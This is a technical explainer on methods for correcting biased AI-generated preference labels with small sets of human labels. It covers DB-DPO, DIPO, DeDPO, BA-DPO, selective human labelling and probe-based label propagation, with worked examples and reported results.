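DB-DPO starts with N pairs labelled by AI and a much smaller number, n, labelled by people. The AI labeller then labels the n human-labelled pairs as well, so that each of them has two labels. If ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss for a hard label, the corrected loss is

L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(AI label) − (1/n) Σ w · [ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label)]

The first sum runs over the AI-labelled pairs and the second over the human-labelled ones. The weight w is 1 when the same model wrote the responses in both sets.

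The bracket is zero wherever the two labels agree. If the AI labeller picks the first response and the person picks the second, the bracket is −log σ(m) + log σ(−m) = −m. Subtracting it adds m to the loss, which contributes a constant gradient of 1 and pushes the margin down. The opposite disagreement pushes the margin up with a gradient of the same size. The human labels therefore change the loss only on pairs where they contradict the AI labeller, but those changes also affect the other pairs through the shared parameters.

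### 500 human labels and 10,000 AI labels

Suppose an AI labeller picks the longer answer in 60% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 comparable pairs labelled by both the AI and people, the AI picks the longer answer 300 times and people pick it 250 times. The AI's estimated bias towards longer answers is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, so the corrected rate for the 10,000 pairs is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.

If the model's preference for longer answers is a single margin m shared by all pairs, training on the AI labels alone pushes m with an average force of 0.60 − σ(m), which reaches zero at m = 0.41. With the correction, the force is 0.50 − σ(m), which reaches zero at m = 0. At a β of 0.1, the uncorrected margin would multiply the odds of the longer answer by 58.

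The corrected rate has a sampling error, since it depends on only 500 human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance of an estimate corrected in this way:

variance = Var(AI label)/N + Var(AI label − human label)/n

The first term is 0.24/10,000, or 0.000024. The second depends on how often the two labels differ, which can't be calculated from the rates of 60% and 50% alone. If they differ on 30% of pairs, the variance of the difference is 0.30 − 0.10² = 0.29, and dividing by 500 gives 0.00058. The typical error is the square root of the two terms' sum, or about 2.5 percentage points. This error leaves a margin of about 0.10 in one direction or the other, which changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

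An estimate from the 500 human labels alone has a typical error of √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points. The corrected estimate is more precise only if the AI labeller and people disagree on fewer than about 25% of pairs. Dorner and colleagues also describe a refinement that takes a weighted average of the corrected and human-only estimates, with the weight chosen to minimise the error. The last column of the table uses this refinement.

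| Pairs where AI and human labels differ | Error of corrected rate | Error of best weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 30% | 2.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 50% | 3.2 points | 2.2 points |

Even an unlimited number of AI labels would reduce the error at 30% disagreement only from 2.46 points to 2.41, whereas quadrupling the human labels would roughly halve it. The correction also adds this noise to every quality the model learns about, including those the AI labeller judges without bias.

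### Responses from a different model

Human-labelled pairs often come from an older public dataset, so their responses may not resemble those that the AI labeller judged. DB-DPO adjusts for this with the weight

w = [π_AI(y₁|x)/π_Hum(y₁|x)] · [π_AI(y₂|x)/π_Hum(y₂|x)]

Here π_AI is the model that wrote the AI-labelled responses and π_Hum is the source of the human-labelled ones. If the first response in a pair is twice as likely under π_AI as under π_Hum and the second is 1.5 times as likely, the pair gets a weight of 2 × 1.5 = 3. When π_Hum is unknown, Xia and colleagues estimate the weights with a classifier trained to tell the two sets of pairs apart. Weighting cannot help with kinds of response that are missing from the human-labelled set.

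The theory bounds how far the trained model falls short of the best one. The part of the bound due to the human labels depends on the disagreement rate divided by the number of human labels, so halving the disagreement rate has the same effect as doubling the number of labels. Errors in the weights add a separate term, which more labels do not reduce.

DIPO, the second method, drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and directly estimates the probability P that people would prefer the response of the model in training, π, to one from the SFT model. At each step, π writes one response to each of a fresh batch of prompts and the SFT model writes two. The AI labeller estimates how likely π's response is to win each comparison. The average of these estimates is then corrected with the human-labelled pairs:

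P = (average AI estimate) − (1/2n) Σ (AI label − human label) · (w₁ − w₂)

A label is 1 if it favours the first response and 0 otherwise. The weight w₁ measures how much more likely the pair is when π writes the first response and the SFT model writes the second than when π_Hum writes both. For w₂, π and the SFT model swap roles. Training raises P minus β times the usual penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

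Like direct RLAIF, DIPO has to run the AI labeller throughout training. DIPO's weights can also become extreme, so the researchers clip them to between 0.8 and 1.25. If the two labels differ on 37% of pairs, this clipping also keeps the correction below about 8 percentage points, however biased the labeller is. The theoretical guarantees apply to unclipped weights.

### Tests with models standing in for people

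Xia and colleagues tested both methods on completing film reviews with positive sentiment, summarising Reddit posts and single-turn dialogue. They built a different bias into the AI labeller for each task: a preference for the first response, for longer summaries, and for text the labeller itself would be likely to write. The labellers agreed with the trusted labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs.

A sentiment classifier supplied the trusted labels for the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the other two tasks, so none came from people. Trusted labels made up 20% of the data by default. The ordinary DPO and IPO baselines trained on the same mixture without a correction, and the "all trusted" models had trusted labels on every pair. The table gives win rates in per cent, against the SFT model for reviews, reference summaries for summaries, and the dataset's preferred responses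 for dialogue. Haiku and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna ("GPT"), which had no part in the training, each judged the summaries and dialogue.

| Method | Reviews | Summaries, Haiku | Summaries, GPT | Dialogue, Haiku | Dialogue, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, mixed labels | 83.1 | 71.8 | 71.9 | 57.0 | 53.8 |
| DB-DPO | 86.8 | 74.6 | 74.1 | 59.7 | 55.4 |
| DPO, all trusted | 89.9 | 81.6 | 77.2 | 64.5 | 58.9 |
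| Online IPO, mixed labels | 70.2 | 65.6 | 67.7 | 58.8 | 54.7 |
| DIPO | 73.5 | 69.8 | 67.0 | 60.6 | 57.1 |
| DIPO+ | 86.8 | 75.8 | 72.2 | 62.7 | 57.6 |
| Online IPO, all trusted | 89.5 | 78.3 | 77.2 | 63.6 | 59.1 |

DB-DPO closes about 30% to 55% of the gap between mixed and fully trusted labels. The gains on reviews and summaries are larger than the sampling error from the test prompts, but the gains on dialogue may not be. Each figure comes from one training run. The weights mattered little for DB-DPO, since setting them all to 1 lowered its win rates on summaries by only about half a point.

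DIPO+ adds a second estimate of P, based on the trusted labels alone, to DIPO's objective. Because both terms estimate the same quantity, adding the second doubles the weight on winning comparisons, which has the same effect as halving β. This change may account for much of DIPO+'s lead over DIPO, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons include it.

They also varied the share of trusted labels on a fixed pool of 14,764 summarisation prompts. With Haiku as the judge, DB-DPO scored 69.5% with 5% trusted labels, 73.4% with 10% and 76.3% with 30%, while uncorrected DPO scored 72.5% with 30%. The correction therefore helped about as much as tripling the number of trusted labels. More trusted labels did not consistently help DIPO, whose win rate with GPT as the judge fell from 67.0% to 63.5% when the share rose from 20% to 30%.

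These comparisons don't include a model trained only on the trusted labels, which would be a useful baseline. The AI labellers disagreed with the trusted labels on 33% to 37% of pairs, and in the worked example that much disagreement makes the fully corrected estimate less precise than one from the human labels alone. The experiments show that correcting poor AI labels is better than mixing them in uncorrected, but they don't show whether a developer should use such labels at all.

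### Image models and poor AI labels

A study of image generators does include that baseline. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, use nearly the same loss as DB-DPO, without the weights, and call it DeDPO. They show that it amounts to ordinary cross-entropy with unusual targets. A pair with only an AI label keeps the AI's probability q as its target. A pair with a human label z, which is 0 or 1, gets

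target = q + [(all pairs)/(human-labelled pairs)] · (z − q)

With human labels on a quarter of the pairs, the factor is 4. If q is 0.8, the target for a human-labelled pair is 1.6 when the person agrees with the AI and −2.4 when the person disagrees. Like the targets in robust DPO, these aren't valid probabilities, but they give the correct average over all the pairs. If people agree with the AI half the time on such pairs, the human-labelled targets average −0.4. The other three quarters of the pairs have a target of 0.8, so the overall average is 0.5, which is the rate at which people agree with the AI.

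The researchers took 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices between images, and kept the human labels on 1,250. They labelled the rest with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can process images, and its labels matched the human ones on about 83% of those pairs. The researchers then trained two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and scored the results with PickScore, a model that predicts human choices. The scores varied by only 0.01 to 0.02 between random seeds.

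| Labels used in training | SD 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

On this measure, the 3,750 corrected AI labels were about as good as 3,750 additional human labels. Without the correction, they had almost no benefit and slightly harmed the smaller model. On a second dataset, where the AI agreed with people on 93% of pairs, the AI labels had less bias to correct and DeDPO's advantage mostly disappeared.

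Human raters placed DeDPO about halfway between uncorrected training and full human labelling, although its PickScore results suggest it matches full human labelling. In a blind test with about 20 raters, DeDPO's images won 54.1% of comparisons with those from uncorrected training, not counting ties. Images from the model trained with full human labelling (5,000 labels) won 54.0% against DeDPO's.

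DeDPO can score lower than training on the human labels alone when the AI labels are poor. Pham and colleagues flipped AI labels at random until only half were correct, which left no information in them. On the smaller model, DeDPO then scored 21.65 and uncorrected DPO scored 21.56, while training on the 1,250 human labels alone scored 21.76. With a labeller this bad, a developer would do better to discard the AI labels.

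In another test, the researchers kept the 1,250 human labels and added progressively more AI-labelled pairs, starting with those PickScore rated best. Uncorrected DPO peaked at 8,800 AI-labelled pairs and then declined. DeDPO improved slightly up to 38,800 pairs but had declined somewhat by 98,800. A model with human labels on every pair also got worse as the pool grew, so the extra pairs were poor and better labels could not have made them useful.

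The labeller must not have learned from the human labels that later correct it. If it has, it will tend to agree with them, and the measured error will be too small. When Pham and colleagues had the model label its own training data, DeDPO raised the score only from 21.79 to 21.84. A developer who recalibrates a labeller on one set of human votes therefore needs a different set to correct it.

### A bias that every labeller shares

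BA-DPO requires no trusted labels, but the developer has to name the bias. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi give each annotator k a number θₖ for how much that annotator favours a chosen attribute, such as length:

P(annotator k prefers the first response) = σ(m + θₖ · d)

Here d is 1 if only the first response has the attribute, −1 if only the second has it, and 0 otherwise. Training fits the biases along with the language model. The bias terms account for part of the votes, so m only has to account for the rest.

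The researchers prove that the votes determine the differences between annotators' biases but not the average bias, provided that the pairs the annotators judge overlap enough. Suppose one annotator picks the longer answer 77% of the time and another picks it 69% of the time. These votes fit biases of 1.2 and 0.8 if the answers are equally good, which means a quality margin of 0. They fit biases of 0.2 and −0.2 equally well if the longer answers really are better, by a margin of 1.0. The difference between the biases is 0.4 either way, but with β at 0.1, the choice between these explanations changes the trained model's odds of giving the longer answer by a factor of about 22,000.

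Adding annotators would not correct a bias they all share, so information about that bias has to come from outside the votes, as it does with a single AI labeller. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute about as common as it was in the SFT model's responses, which assumes that this rate was right, but a developer can set a different target rate. Ferrara and colleagues also suggest estimating the shared bias from a few judgements by annotators known to be unbiased, but they have not tried this.

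In the main test, 60 simulated annotators compared answers signed with different first names, and most favoured names associated with women. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, DPO raised the probability of such a name from about 0.50 to 0.96, while BA-DPO kept it at 0.55 or below. Across two name-based biases and two models, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the change that DPO caused. Its estimates of the individual annotators' biases also correlated with their actual biases at 0.95 and 0.98.

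With MultiPref's 227 real annotators, BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length that DPO had added. Nobody knows how much it should have removed. After BA-DPO, however, the small model no longer predicted the annotators' votes noticeably better on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs, which suggests that little of the bias remained. BA-DPO corrects only biases that the developer has named.

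### Sending selected pairs to people

The methods so far assume that people label an ordinary sample of pairs. Another approach is to have people label the pairs that the AI labeller is most likely to get wrong and use AI labels for the rest. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that learns which pairs to send to people, and *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work.

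Ding and colleagues estimate how wrong the labeller is by comparing its probability q with the average probability μ from three larger models. The expected squared error is

s = μ(1 − q)² + (1 − μ)q²

If the labeller gives 0.9 and the larger models average 0.3, s is 0.57. If they all give 0.5, s is 0.25. The method therefore prioritises pairs on which the labeller is confidently wrong over pairs on which it is unsure. It also gives extra weight to people whose preferences the labeller predicts badly, and to any group the developer chooses to favour. If a group makes up a tenth of the people, doubling its weight can raise its share of the human labels to more than a third.

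With true labels on 20% of pairs and the labeller's soft targets on the rest, DPO achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement in predicting preferences that it achieved with true labels on every pair. When the true labels went to the pairs on which the labeller was least certain, it achieved 40% to 49%. The preferences came from simulated people, though, and the whole improvement was only about one or two points on a 100-point scale. The labeller was also a small model with 4 billion parameters, and a developer who can run the three larger models could use them to label the remaining pairs.

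*RLTHF* (2025) describes a method that needs no larger models. It trains a reward model on the AI labels, looks for pairs where the reward model's scores suggest the label is wrong, and sends those pairs to people. This should work well for scattered mistakes. But if the AI labeller always favours longer answers, the reward model will learn to do the same, and its scores won't reveal the affected labels.

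Selected pairs are also a bad basis for DB-DPO's correction. Suppose an AI labeller is wrong on 10% of all pairs but on 50% of those sent to people. Subtracting the error measured on the selected pairs would overcorrect the rest. Weighting each selected pair by the inverse of its selection probability fixes this if every pair could have been selected, but Ding and colleagues' method always takes the highest-scoring pairs, so the others have no chance. The simplest remedy is to reserve some of the human labels for pairs drawn at random.

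People can also check the data used to train a reward model. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 annotators verified fewer than 500,000 pairs over about nine months, and these pairs guided the automatic selection of millions more. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 290,000 of the selected pairs, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding 12 million unselected pairs to the initial data produced almost no gain.

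### Spreading a few labels through a model's activations

When no AI labeller predicts a group's preferences well, a developer can train one on a few hundred of that group's labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) does this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes as input a model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally while processing text). Galatolo and Beloucif run the model on each response in up to 500 labelled pairs, record the last token's activations in the middle layers, and train the probe to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. The probe then scores both responses in each of about 50,000 new pairs and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred.

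On Anthropic's dialogue data, the probe picked the human-preferred response 57% to 62% of the time, and annotators agree with one another only about 63% of the time. Models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters did no better than chance on this dataset when asked directly which response was better. But the largest of them scored 90% on Nectar and 71% on UltraFeedback, so the probe is mainly useful where asking a model fails.

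Galatolo and Beloucif compared DPO on the 50,000 probe labels with DPO on only the 500 original labels. A judge model preferred the probe-labelled version for four of the five models tested. For the largest model, it preferred that version in 47% of comparisons and the other in 29%, and the rest were ties. DPO needed between 1,000 and 2,500 real labels to match the probe-labelled version, so the probe made the 500 labels as useful as two to five times that number. DPO on 50,000 real labels was clearly better than DPO on the probe labels.

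The researchers consider IPO more tolerant of the probe's errors, because IPO models trained on probe labels often matched or beat those trained on the 50,000 original labels. I doubt that label quality explains this. On Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO models trained on random labels usually beat those trained on probe labels, so something other than the labels must have decided many of these comparisons. Smoothing the labels, as conservative DPO does, is a better-supported remedy. With an assumed error rate of 0.4, DPO models trained on probe labels lost 33% of comparisons with those trained on the original labels, down from 63% without smoothing.

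The probe may be most useful for groups whose preferences differ from the ones developers usually train for. On PRISM, which records annotators' backgrounds, preferred and rejected responses had clearly different average activations in a pretrained model, but the difference shrank or vanished after the usual preference training. A probe still applies one rule to every pair, so its errors can be as systematic as those of any other AI labeller.

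### How much human data a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much a corrected AI judge can reduce the number of trusted labels needed to evaluate a model. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often a model's answers are right, and has a random sample of trusted labels and any number of AI judgements. If ρ is the correlation between the trusted labels and the judge's verdicts, no unbiased estimate can be more precise than one based on 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many trusted labels alone.

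In the worked example, 30% disagreement gives a ρ² of 0.17. At that level, even unlimited AI labels could make 500 human labels only as useful as 600 human labels. At 20% disagreement they could be as useful as 800, and at 10% as useful as 1,500.

The main theorem shows that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed. For example, suppose a model and its judge each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right and make independent errors. The judge will mark 18% of the model's answers wrong, but half of those answers will be right. Here ρ² is 0.39, so adding the judge's labels makes a set of trusted labels worth at most as much as a set 1.6 times as large.

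Tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and MT-Bench gave similar results. AI labels could reduce the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two, and often by far less, except when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. High agreement with people does not guarantee any reduction. For example, a judge that approves of nearly everything will agree with people about a model that is nearly always right, but its verdicts reveal little about where that model fails.

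Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when the judge is much stronger than the model. The limit also assumes random sampling and an unbiased estimate of one average score. Preference training does not have to meet those conditions, so DeDPO's fourfold saving, as measured by PickScore, does not contradict the theorem.

The human labels also have to cover each model under evaluation. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that a judge's bias differs between the models it scores. One shared correction for two models often exaggerated the difference between them, while correcting each model with its own labels gave the most reliable results. Uncorrected comparisons were sometimes accurate, but only because the two biases happened to cancel. To check whether VDPO beats DPO, for instance, a developer would need human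 labels on both models' answers.
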